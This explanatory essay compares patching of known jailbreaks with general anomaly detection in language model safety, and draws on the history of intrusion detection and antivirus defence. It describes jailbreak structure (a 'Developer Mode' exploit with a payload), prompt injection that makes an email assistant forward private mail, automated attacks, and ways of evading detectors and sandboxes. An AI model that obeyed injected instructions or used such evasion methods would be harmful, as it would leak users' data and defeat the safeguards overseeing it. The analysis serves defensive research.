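# Attack-specific patching and general anomaly defences in language model safety

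## What is the difference between patching known attacks and detecting unknown ones?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a chemical weapon. People keep finding ways around that training, and developers respond in two broad ways. In attack-specific patching, they collect the attacks that have worked, change the model or a filter in front of it until those attacks fail, and repeat this when new ones appear. The other approach is to try to build a defence that stops attacks nobody has seen yet.

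Computer security has faced the same choice for about forty years. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) describes two families of tools for detecting network break-ins. Misuse detection compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns that identify known attacks. For example, Snort, one of the earliest such tools, can search the requests reaching a Linux web server for the name of the file that lists its user accounts. Anomaly detection uses a record of normal traffic and flags whatever departs from it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

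*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compares the detectors that guard language models to antivirus software and finds that they also become less effective over time. A detector trained on one month of attacks from 2023 missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers still usually calibrate defences on a fixed set of known attack methods, while new methods keep appearing after deployment.

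### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and activations

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks because the attacker is the person using the model. Piet and colleagues split a typical jailbreak into an exploit and a payload. One popular example from June 2023 told ChatGPT to act as if it were in a "Developer Mode" and ended with a blank space for a question. The story about Developer Mode is the exploit, and the harmful question that goes in the blank is the payload. Attackers can pair one exploit with many payloads, or one payload with many exploits, so it matters which of the two a defence learns to recognize.

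In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text while working for someone else follows them. For instance, an email assistant might forward private messages to the attacker. NIST traces the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through a single channel, so text that a model should only summarize can act as a command. An injection need not contain anything harmful in itself, since forwarding an email is an ordinary request when the user makes it.

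A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, and these vectors are called activations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) feed activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to an activation probe, a small classifier that outputs a score for whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

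### Counting successes and errors

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful result. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. The rate was 12.4% when they simply made harmful requests, and 84.9% when they also wrote the opening words of the model's reply.

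Detectors need two further measures, because they can go wrong in two directions. The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that a detector misses, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Piet and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a publicly available jailbreak detector, at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless queries, and it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks. Their full dataset holds 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries. Applying the two rates to all of it gives roughly these counts:

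| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 3,389 | 511 | 3,900 |
| Harmless queries | 197 | 19,453 | 19,650 |

The false negative rate is 511 out of 3,900, and the false positive rate is 197 out of 19,650. Jailbreaks make up a sixth of this dataset, far more than in ordinary traffic, which makes any detector look better than it would in practice. A detector gives each input a score, and its operator picks the threshold for flagging it. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users. To summarise performance across all thresholds, researchers often use the AUROC, which is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

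When a detector misses an attack, the model behind it may still refuse, so the detector's false negative rate can differ widely from the attack success rate of the whole system.

### Two questions that sort the defences

Defences differ in what developers build them from and what they act on. Developers can use known attacks, known harmful content, or normal behaviour only. The resulting defence can act on the model's input or output text, or on its activations.

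In adversarial training, developers attack a model using known methods and train it to refuse, so the training works on the text that the model writes. This tends to protect the model better against the attacks used in training than against others. Zou and colleagues tested a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained against GCG, an automated search for strings of characters that make a model comply. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time, while PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded 59.9% of the time.

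Filters can also be trained on known attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) propose watching for new jailbreaks, having a language model write many variations on each, and retraining the filter on those. A defence that uses activations is not necessarily more general. The classifier in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) takes a model's activations as input, but it is trained on examples of jailbreak and benign prompts, so it is also built from known attacks.

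Other defences learn from harmful content, whatever attack produced it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that judge the text of a conversation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train them on synthetic examples, guided by written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and add probes that score the same kind of content from activations. The Gemini probes are an especially clear example because Kramár and colleagues trained them on harmful cyber requests and harmless requests that resemble them, and used jailbreaks only in the final test. Circuit breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues, also learn from harmful texts, but they change the model itself. Extra training makes its activations diverge from their usual pattern when it starts to produce harmful output.

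The remaining defences are built from normal behaviour alone. Some examine text. Perplexity filters, for example, flag input that a language model rates as very improbable, such as the gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request. Others examine the model's activations, an idea that goes back to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which was not written with jailbreaks in mind. It describes a hypothetical model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault, and looks for a way to tell whether the model expects the diamond to stay put or expects someone to tamper with the cameras. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) turned this idea into a working detector, which summarizes the centre and spread of a model's internal features on trusted examples, then scores each new example by its distance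 from that centre.

| Built from | Acts on text | Acts on activations |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Adversarial training; filters retrained on past jailbreaks | Classifiers trained to separate jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones |
| Labelled harmful content | Text classifiers such as Constitutional Classifiers | Circuit breakers; most activation probes |
| Normal behaviour only | Perplexity filters | Mechanistic anomaly detectors |

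Some defences combine the two approaches. In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) first train classifiers on labelled safe and unsafe questions, then fit an anomaly detector to the scores that safe questions receive. Qian and colleagues model the activations that each known attack method produces and raise an alarm when a stream of attack prompts fits none of these models, so their system treats known attacks as normal. Two versions of the method detected 46% and 65% of unseen attack sources.

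### Why harm detection is not anomaly detection

Circuit breakers and most probes learn from labelled harmful content. One argument for this is that attackers can disguise a request in endless ways but want comparatively few harmful things from a model. Zou and colleagues argue that a developer therefore only has to cover a well-defined set of harmful outputs, rather than foresee every input that might cause trouble. They call their method "attack-agnostic" because the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack that elicited it. In Piet and colleagues' terms, the defence learns the payload, meaning the harmful content, and ignores the exploit used to elicit it.

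That independence has to be tested empirically, and it probably holds only in part. Liang and colleagues trained one classifier per layer on questions with no attacks applied, then ran attacked questions through them. On average, the attacked questions scored between the safe and the unsafe ones, so the attacks had made harmful content look less harmful inside the model, but not safe. The remaining gap between attacked and safe questions is large enough for a detector to use, but an attacker who knew about the detector could try to close it.

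In computer security terms, harm detectors are closer to misuse detection than to anomaly detection. Rimmer and colleagues define an anomaly detector as one that uses only benign data and flags any pattern that deviates far enough from it. A harm detector instead needs labelled examples of the harm it looks for. Security researchers say that misuse detectors work under a closed-world assumption, which means that their training data must cover every category they will meet. For a harm detector, the training data doesn't have to cover every attack, but it does have to cover every kind of harm. For example, nothing in the training of a probe for cyber misuse would make it respond to a request for a nerve agent, however the request was worded.

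An anomaly detector might catch that request if such requests look unusual. It might equally flag a harmless user who writes in a rare dialect or pastes in an obscure file format, because it only measures distance from the norm. Rimmer and colleagues call this the core drawback of the approach. They write that anomaly detection works well only if attacks look abnormal and abnormal events are malicious. The second condition seems hard to meet for a chatbot that anyone may ask about anything. So security's long trouble with anomaly detectors is not direct evidence against probes and circuit breakers, but neither can these defences be assumed to share the anomaly detector's claimed ability to catch kinds of threat that nobody has listed.

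### What escaping the arms race would take

Zou and colleagues describe circuit breakers as "a promising path forward in the adversarial arms race". To leave that race, a defence would have to stop attacks it was not trained on, even when attackers know about the defence, without needing a new fix for each attack or raising more false alarms than users will tolerate.

Attacks left out of a defence's training can be more or less similar to those included. Peng and colleagues let their filters learn from requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII code and tested them on requests in Morse code, a new variant of the same kind of attack. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), a study of probes that flag malicious inputs to AI agents, uses a harder test, reporting every result on a benchmark excluded from the probe's training data. These benchmarks still contain only attacks that somebody had already collected,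 and future attacks may differ more from the ones used in training.

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on traffic volume. An earlier version of Constitutional Classifiers refused 0.38% of real traffic, about one exchange in 260, and Cunningham and colleagues say that this and the extra computation it required limited its use. Their newer system flags 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000.

Evaluations most easily skip the requirement that a defence hold against informed attackers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence or adjusts it to the defence's responses. Piet and colleagues state that they assume attackers who do neither. Kramár and colleagues did test probes against adaptive attacks, and report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate. NIST cites a theoretical result by the computer scientist Florian Tramèr that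 detecting inputs built to fool a classifier is equivalent to classifying them robustly. Robust classification is itself very hard, so adding a detector is not an easy way around the problem.

The rapid response strategy fails the requirement of needing no new fixes by design, because it works by making fixes quickly. Automation makes the distinction between patching and general detection somewhat less clear. Piet and colleagues had a detector retrain itself every week on its own labels, with no further human labelling, and its false negative rate fell from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is still patching, and they say it breaks down when a completely novel attack arrives.

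A defence can fall short of all this and still be worth having if it makes each new attack harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues measured how many hours testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to all eight questions in a set about weapons. Testers found four against the earlier classifiers, taking 27 hours on average, and one against a redesigned version, which took 100 hours. They found none in more than 1,700 hours of testing the final system, the one with probes. The times for individual jailbreaks are self-reported, and a single success is weak evidence for an average. The effort required also depends on who is attacking. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for an intermediate version, but expert testers from outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

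The dollar cost of an attack is a more comparable measure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, ranks models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, so it can give only a lower bound on their cost.

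## Why did anomaly detection struggle to replace signatures on computer networks?

In 1987 Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, published *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which most later work on anomaly detection builds on. Its hypothesis is that anyone who exploits a weakness in a computer system has to use the system abnormally, so comparing their activity with a record of normal use should expose them. For example, someone guessing passwords causes an unusual number of failed logins, and an intruder with a stolen account may log in at odd hours or from an unfamiliar place.

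Denning's model keeps a statistical profile of each user. It might record how much processor time a user's sessions take, work out the mean and standard deviation, and flag any session more than *d* standard deviations from the mean. As long as the user's habits stay the same, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that this test will flag at most 1/*d*² of normal sessions, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *d* = 4, that is at most one session in 16, and usually far fewer.

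Nothing in this calculation refers to intrusions, and Denning listed as an open question whether the method could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies.

### Learning what a program normally does

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of users because programs behave more consistently. They took inspiration from the immune system's ability to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. They recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to do things like open a file or start another program. They then noted which calls normally follow which, and how many calls apart.

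Suppose that a small program normally makes six calls: open, read, write, read, write, close. Looking two calls ahead gives this table of normal patterns:

| Call | Next call | Call after next |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | write |
| read | write | read or close |
| write | read or close | write |
| close | none | none |

If an attacker takes control partway through and makes the program start another program, the calls become open, read, write, execute, write, close. The table has no entry for "execute", so the four pairs that include it are mismatches. Two are neighbours (write then execute, and execute then write), and two are calls two places apart (read then execute, and execute then close). A sequence of six calls contains five pairs of neighbours and four pairs of calls two places apart, so the score is 4 out of 9, or 44%.

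Real scores were much lower, because an attack adds a few odd calls to a long run of ordinary ones. Forrest and colleagues mainly studied sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix machines. They sent 112 test messages through it, producing more than 1.5 million calls, but the resulting table had only about 1,500 entries. After the first 3,000 calls or so, almost no new patterns appeared. This was encouraging because such a detector works only if normal behaviour is stable and is a small fraction of what is possible.

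They then ran four known attacks, three on sendmail and one on a printing program. With sequences of six calls, the clearest attacks scored around 4%, the printing attack scored 1.4%, and the faintest attack scored 0.3%. They also tried a harmless mistake, in which two users' accounts forward mail to each other in an endless loop. It scored 1.8%, higher than two of the attacks, so any threshold low enough to catch every attack would also have flagged the loop. An administrator would probably want to know about a forwarding loop, but could not tell from the score whether the problem was a loop or an attack.

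The experiment did not measure how often ordinary mail would cause a false alarm. Forrest and colleagues built the table from artificial messages and added every mismatch they found, which guaranteed that normal mail would score zero. They said that a regularly used mail server still needed to be studied.

### Attacks that look normal

In the invented example, the sequence open, read, write, close matches the table. It would also match if the file were a list of passwords, because the method doesn't check the details of each call, including which file the program opens. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that their method would almost certainly miss an attack that produced only normal calls, such as an intruder grabbing a file in the instant before a privileged program restricts access to it.

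In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002), David Wagner and Paolo Soto showed that attackers could deliberately evade anomaly detection. There are usually several ways to reach the same goal, and an attacker who knows the detector can pick one that fits its profile of normal behaviour. Adjusting the threshold does not help, because such an attack is not an anomaly by the detector's definition. The defender can leave the attacker less room by recording more detail, such as file names, but a more detailed profile takes more data to learn, and more harmless activity will fall outside it.

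### What signatures offered instead

Martin Roesch released Snort, the signature tool, in 1998. A Snort rule selects traffic by protocol, address and port, searches it for specified text or bytes, and displays a message if it finds them. An analyst who gets an alarm can therefore see which attack the rule was written for and check whether the target was vulnerable. If a rule keeps raising false alarms, the administrator can edit it or switch it off without touching the others. When a new attack appears, one person can write a rule and administrators of thousands of networks can download it.

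Signature detectors also raised false alarms. In *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lippmann, Fried and colleagues built a simple detector that counted 30 suspicious keywords, such as "permission denied", in network sessions. Even at 500 false alarms a day, it caught fewer than 30% of attacks in which an ordinary user gains administrator powers. Detectors with better rules performed much better, but people had to write those rules.

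### The DARPA evaluations

That keyword detector was a baseline in the first large comparison of intrusion detectors, which MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran in 1998 for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers considered recording traffic from a working network, but this would have exposed private information, so they built a simulated Air Force base instead. Software imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail, browsing the web and logging in to remote computers, and a few real machines simulated thousands.

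Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic that included attacks not seen in training. The evaluators compared detection rates at 10 false alarms a day, because they considered a system that produces hundreds a day almost unusable. The test network carried about 66,000 normal sessions a day, so 10 false alarms is a false positive rate of about 0.015%. That is lower than the 0.05% of traffic that Anthropic's newest classifiers flag. On a network with a hundred times as much traffic, the same rate would mean 1,000 false alarms a day.

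A second round followed a year later, which Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, in *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, designed to focus on new attacks. The main results of the two rounds, for the best systems in each category of attack, were as follows:

| | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | 6 | 8 |
| Training and test data | 7 weeks and 2 weeks | 3 weeks and 2 weeks |
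| Known attacks detected | 63% to 93%, depending on category | 72% on average |
| New attacks detected | Below 25% in two categories; about the same as known attacks in the other two | 19% on average |

The two categories with the steep drop in 1998 were denial-of-service attacks, which crash or overload a machine, and attacks that give an outsider access to one. In the other two categories, new attacks resembled old ones. For instance, attackers gaining administrator powers exploited different flaws but often opened the same kind of command window, which the detectors had learned to spot.

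Where the resemblance was weaker, small changes, such as scanning a network more slowly or downloading smaller files, defeated some systems. Almost every system missed an attack that sent one user roughly 10,000 identical emails within a few seconds. A person looking at the traffic would have noticed it immediately, but the training data contained nothing like it. Another new attack in 1998 disguised an intruder's commands as ordinary web browsing, and the top three systems all missed it.

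Most of these systems relied on handwritten rules or patterns learned from labelled attacks, so the results seemed to strongly support anomaly detection. Lippmann and colleagues concluded from the first round that researchers should look for ways to detect new attacks instead of extending rule-based systems. One somewhat promising entry used neural networks to learn normal sequences of system calls, much as Forrest's method did with a table, in order to detect users gaining administrator privileges on a machine running Solaris. It caught all 22 such attacks, with slightly more than 10 false alarms a day. Two rule-based systems caught 77% and 91% of them, but with less than one false alarm a day.

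For the 1999 round, MIT Lincoln Laboratory supplied two weeks of attack-free traffic so that participants could train anomaly detectors. The neural network system again caught every attack of this type on Solaris, 11 in all, but this time two rule-based systems did too. The neural network had matched the best rules in an area where rules already worked well, on a machine that kept unusually detailed logs. This is weak evidence about whether anomaly detection could find new attacks in network traffic, where rules were failing.

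### Problems with the test data

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh questioned whether the results of Lincoln Laboratory's evaluation would carry over to any real network. The laboratory said that its simulated traffic was similar to traffic sampled at Air Force bases, but it published no statistics to support this beyond saying that the words and word pairs in emails matched. False alarm rates depend almost entirely on normal traffic, so unrealistic simulated traffic could make them meaningless. McHugh also objected that participants could tune their systems to a known mix of attacks and normal traffic, which nobody can do on a live network. He called the keyword baseline, which was meant to represent commercial products, a straw man. Still, he knew of no other large-scale attempt at an objective comparison.

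*An analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory evaluation data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) compared the evaluation's simulated traffic with real traffic from a university server. It found quirks in the simulation that could let an anomaly detector catch attacks for the wrong reasons, with an artificially low false alarm rate. The best-known quirk involves a counter in each packet that goes down by one at every router. Some attack packets had counter values that never occurred in the simulated background traffic, so a detector could flag them without learning anything about attacks. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the data, the five anomaly detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

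This undermines the evidence for anomaly detectors more than the evidence against signatures. A strange counter value does little to help a rule that searches for a particular attack, but an anomaly detector flags anything unusual, including mistakes by the people who built the test.

### Why machine learning did not solve the problem

By 2010 researchers had published many anomaly detectors based on machine learning, yet network operators used very few of them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. Both had practical experience with intrusion detection, since Paxson had created the network monitor now called Zeek and Sommer was one of its main developers. They argued that intrusion detection differs from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded, and that the differences make it much harder.

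Sommer and Paxson argued that learning algorithms are good at finding things similar to examples they have already seen. An online shop recommends books by matching a customer with similar customers. A spam filter is trained on large collections of both spam and legitimate mail, and classifies a new message by which of the two it resembles more. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity, and they would have to cover all of it. Sommer and Paxson therefore thought machine learning was better suited to finding variations on known attacks than to finding entirely new ones.

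Mistakes also matter more in security. A bad book recommendation does almost no harm, and most people can put up with occasional spam. Each false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can compromise a whole organization. Because attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is tiny, as Stefan Axelsson had shown a decade earlier.

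An analyst also has to work out what an alarm means. Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between finding that traffic is unusual and knowing that it is an attack. Closing that gap takes knowledge that is not in the traffic, since a large transfer between two private computers might break the rules at a bank and be routine at a university. A Snort alarm comes with the name of the attack its rule was written to detect. With an anomaly score, the analyst has to find out why the session looked odd, and often there is no interesting reason.

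Anomaly detection is harder on networks because traffic varies so much even when nothing is wrong. The amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change enormously within seconds or hours. Faulty software also continually sends small numbers of malformed but harmless packets. Averaging over longer periods gives a more stable picture of normal traffic, but it hides attacks that consist of only a few packets.

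The last difficulty is testing whether a detector works. Real network traffic contains private messages and passwords, so organizations rarely share it, and removing the sensitive parts can also remove information a detector needs. Researchers were still using the DARPA data in 2010, more than ten years after its creation, despite its known flaws and changes in internet use.

Sommer and Paxson worried less about evasion. They thought that tailoring an attack to the weaknesses of one learned detector took considerable skill and effort, and that most attackers would choose easier targets. This was reasonable for networks in 2010, but it does not apply well to chatbots. A jailbreak is designed from the start to get past a model's defences, and its author can often try hundreds of versions with little effort.

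### Narrower tasks

Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning could still be useful, but they recommended starting from a specific threat and choosing a method to suit it, instead of starting from a method and looking for anomalies in general. A narrower task makes it easier to define normal activity and interpret departures from it. They also wanted researchers to reduce the burden of false alarms, and to examine why a detector flagged some cases and missed others, since a good detection rate can come from a flaw in the data.

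Inspecting web requests is a good example of a narrow task. If a website form asks for a customer number, nearly every legitimate entry will be a short string of digits. An entry full of punctuation and database commands is probably an attempt to make the site's database run those commands. Rimmer and colleagues report that Zeek can catch such attacks by inspecting the text of web requests, because the attacks contain unusual characters. An analyst can see from those characters why the request is suspicious. Zeek also relies on scripts in which people have specified what to look for, so they have already done some of the interpretation.

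The argument still seemed to hold in 2022. Rimmer and colleagues wrote that, after 40 years of effort, intrusion detection systems regularly raise false alarms and sometimes fail to stop intrusions. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, published the same year by Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and colleagues, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found at least three methodological pitfalls in every one. It also compared a well-known neural network detector with a simple statistical check on how many packets arrived in each time window. The simple check did at least as well on traffic from an attack by the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices.

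For *99% False Positives*, also from 2022, Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed analysts in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organization's systems. Analysts said that most of their alarms were false, but many of these alarms had correctly detected what they were designed to detect. The activity had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator running an unusual command. This is another example of the semantic gap, which affects signatures as well as anomaly detectors.

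The growth of encryption since 2010 has favoured anomaly detection. Most internet traffic is now encrypted, so tools that search packets for known text often can't read them. Rimmer and colleagues describe an alternative that uses only summaries of each connection, such as which machines communicated, when, and how much data they exchanged. These summaries contain no text to match against a signature, but they show when a computer that normally sends out a few megabytes a day suddenly sends several gigabytes. This can expose attackers who broke in undetected, because they usually still have to get the stolen data out.

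Anomaly detection is still used where the quantity measured is simple and a large departure from normal has few innocent explanations. Network operators use it to spot floods of traffic meant to knock a website offline. Companies use it to flag accounts that log in from two distant countries within an hour, usually alongside signatures and other signals. Banks use it to compare card payments with a customer's past spending. They get plenty of false alarms, but can settle many of them easily by texting the customer.

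## How did malware defence deal with programs it had never seen?

Antivirus software has an advantage over a network monitor because it can examine a suspicious program before the program runs. But Fred Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no analysis can separate every harmful program from every harmless one, even though the code determines what a program will do.

Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose that someone builds a detector, D, that correctly answers whether any given program is a virus. An attacker can then write a program, P, that contains a copy of D and follows three steps:

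1. Run D on P.
2. If D answers "virus", stop without infecting anything.
3. If D answers "not a virus", infect another program.

If D answers "virus", P is harmless, and if D answers "not a virus", P spreads. D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist. Cohen argued that watching a program's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, can legitimately produce a new version of itself, which makes it a virus by Cohen's definition. Telling a legitimate run from an attack would require judging the compiler's input perfectly.

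The proof only rules out a detector that never makes mistakes, and doesn't establish how many mistakes a detector must make. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be detected. For example, if a virus always has 1234567 as its first line, the computer can refuse to run programs that start with that line, but the attacker can evade this check by changing the line to 123456. Three years before Denning's model, Cohen also suggested flagging activity that is rare in normal use, and warned that an attacker who knew the threshold could stay below it.

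### Signatures, disguises and emulation

Early antivirus products worked much like Cohen's first-line check. Analysts studied a captured virus and picked a short sequence of bytes found only in it, called a signature, and the product searched files for that signature. A signature detects every exact copy of the virus and any variant that keeps those bytes. Well-chosen signatures cause few false alarms, but somebody has to capture the virus before analysts can create one.

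Around 1990, virus writers began to release polymorphic viruses, which look different in every file they infect. The virus's main body is encrypted, and a component called a mutation engine writes a new decryption routine for each copy. Two copies do the same thing but may have no sequence of bytes in common that is useful for detection. Carey Nachenberg wrote in *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) that antivirus companies often spent days or months on detecting a single polymorphic virus.

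These viruses had to decrypt themselves to run. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how antivirus companies exploited this with a technique called generic decryption. The product runs a suspicious file in an emulator, a software imitation of a computer, lets the virus decrypt itself there, and then searches for an ordinary signature. This can detect a known virus under new disguises, but it does not extend to new viruses, because an analyst still has to know what the decrypted body looks like. It adds few false alarms, because the last step is still a signature match. The main drawback is that emulation takes time, so the product needs a limit on how long to run a file before giving up.

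Attackers responded with viruses that waited before decrypting or checked whether they were running in an emulator. Some wrote metamorphic viruses, which rewrite their whole code with each copy, so they look different even after decryption. *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps) analyses one such virus.

Heuristics are looser rules about what malicious programs tend to have in common, such as code for writing into other programs. They can catch a virus that nobody has catalogued, but they also flag legitimate software that shares the same features. Installers modify other programs, for instance, and some commercial software encrypts its own code to deter piracy.

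Heuristics still cause many false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the harmless files that 20 antivirus products flagged in a March 2026 test, and the name each product gave the supposed threat. F-Secure raised 19 false alarms, and 13 of the names begin with "HEUR". Malwarebytes raised 23, and 14 of the names refer to heuristics, AI or machine learning. The list doesn't show how much malware the same rules caught, so the rules may still be worth having.

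Attackers can also test their malware before releasing it. VirusTotal, a public website, scans any file with dozens of antivirus products, and malware developers often submit early versions and edit them until none of the products flags them.

### Monitoring behaviour and checking reputation

Attackers can usually rewrite a program more easily than they can find a different way to do the same damage. Ransomware has to encrypt its victim's files, whatever its code looks like. Behavioural detectors therefore monitor what a program does, either on the user's computer or in a sandbox, an isolated machine where it can do no harm. They generalize across different programs that act alike, including some harmless ones, since backup software also reads thousands of files and writes encrypted copies.

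In response, attackers wrote malware that recognizes a sandbox and does nothing suspicious there. They also began using tools already on the victim's computer, much as Wagner and Soto's mimicry attacks used normal system calls. The Polish lab AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) recorded 4,038 uses of certutil, a Windows tool for managing security certificates, in that month's test. Security products can't simply block such tools, because Windows and its administrators need them.

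Cloud reputation systems judge a file by how common it is, how long it has existed and who published it, rather than by its contents. The antivirus product sends a fingerprint of the file to the vendor's servers, which hold these records. A virus that produces a different file for each victim looks suspicious because nobody else has that file. A small company's new program can look suspicious for the same reason, and AV-Comparatives notes that vendors sometimes excuse a false alarm by saying that the software was too new. Attackers can get around reputation checks by stealing a trusted publisher's digital signature or by working through trusted programs.

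AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) shows how much these layers add. The 20 products tested scanned 10,000 recent malware samples and detected an average of 91.2% offline and 96.8% online. The testers then ran the samples that the scans had missed, so that behavioural detectors could react, and the average share blocked rose to 99.79%. AV-Comparatives adds that keeping some detection rules on the vendor's servers stops malware authors from adapting to them quickly.

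### How learned classifiers go out of date

A learned classifier is trained on many programs labelled harmful or harmless. It can weigh thousands of features together, so it can detect a new harmful program that doesn't exactly match any one pattern. By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting almost perfect results for such classifiers on Android apps. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) showed that much of this success came from how researchers ran their tests.

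Researchers usually tested malware classifiers by cross-validation, which shuffles all the apps, splits them into ten parts, and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. The training data then includes apps newer than the test apps, and relatives of almost every malware family in the test. In real use, though, a classifier cannot be trained on apps from the future. Some studies also took their malware and harmless apps from different years, so a classifier could do well just by telling old apps from new ones, much as an anomaly detector could exploit the odd packet counters in the DARPA data.

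Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, the share they estimated for Android apps in general. They trained classifiers on the apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. A well-known classifier called DREBIN scored 0.91 in cross-validation but 0.58 on the later apps. Another, MaMaDroid, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Its developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on data that was 86% malware. A deep learning classifier using the same features as DREBIN did somewhat better on the later apps, scoring 0.64.

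Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, followed the decline for longer, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014. The one that did best at the start had these average results:

| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month of 2013 and of 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
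| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The classifier came to miss most malware while raising fewer false alarms, so an operator who judged it by user complaints would have thought it was improving. Scores partly recovered between 2019 and 2022, then dropped again in 2024. Both studies counted an app as malware if at least four products on VirusTotal flagged it, and left out apps flagged by one to three. This excluded the most ambiguous cases, so accuracy in real use may be lower.

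These classifiers used static features, which come from a program's files without running it. A program's behaviour seems to change more slowly than these features. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on Windows programs seen up to September 2019 and tested them on programs from the following 12 months. They had Gemini 3 Pro read sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs and write rules describing the suspicious behaviour. They discarded every rule that matched any of 7,006 harmless programs or failed a technical check, leaving 8,648 of 13,998 rules. When few rules matched a program, Gemini judged whether it was malicious.

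A static classifier initially missed less than 5% of malware from families it had seen in training, but by the end of the year it missed about 15%. The rule-based system's miss rate stayed between 3% and 7%. It also missed less malware from new families than the classifier did in 11 of the 12 months, because new malware often shared some behaviour with older malware.

Checking the rules against harmless programs greatly reduced false positives. When Gemini judged sandbox reports by itself, it caught 96.2% of malware but flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. In one case it classed a program as suspicious for changing the computer's internet proxy settings, but a rule for that behaviour matched 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs. With the checked rules, the false positive rate was 0.24%. A majority vote among the rules, Gemini and the static classifier reduced it to 0.03%.

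These old programs may have been in Gemini's training data, so Saul and colleagues repeated the test with malware from 2026. The rules caught 93.9%, almost the same as before. However, the malware used to write the rules also came from 2026, so the test provides little evidence about how detection declines over time. Most of the malware that the rules missed had crashed or hidden its behaviour in the sandbox, leaving little in the report to match. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that classifiers trained on sandbox data become much less accurate on real users' computers.

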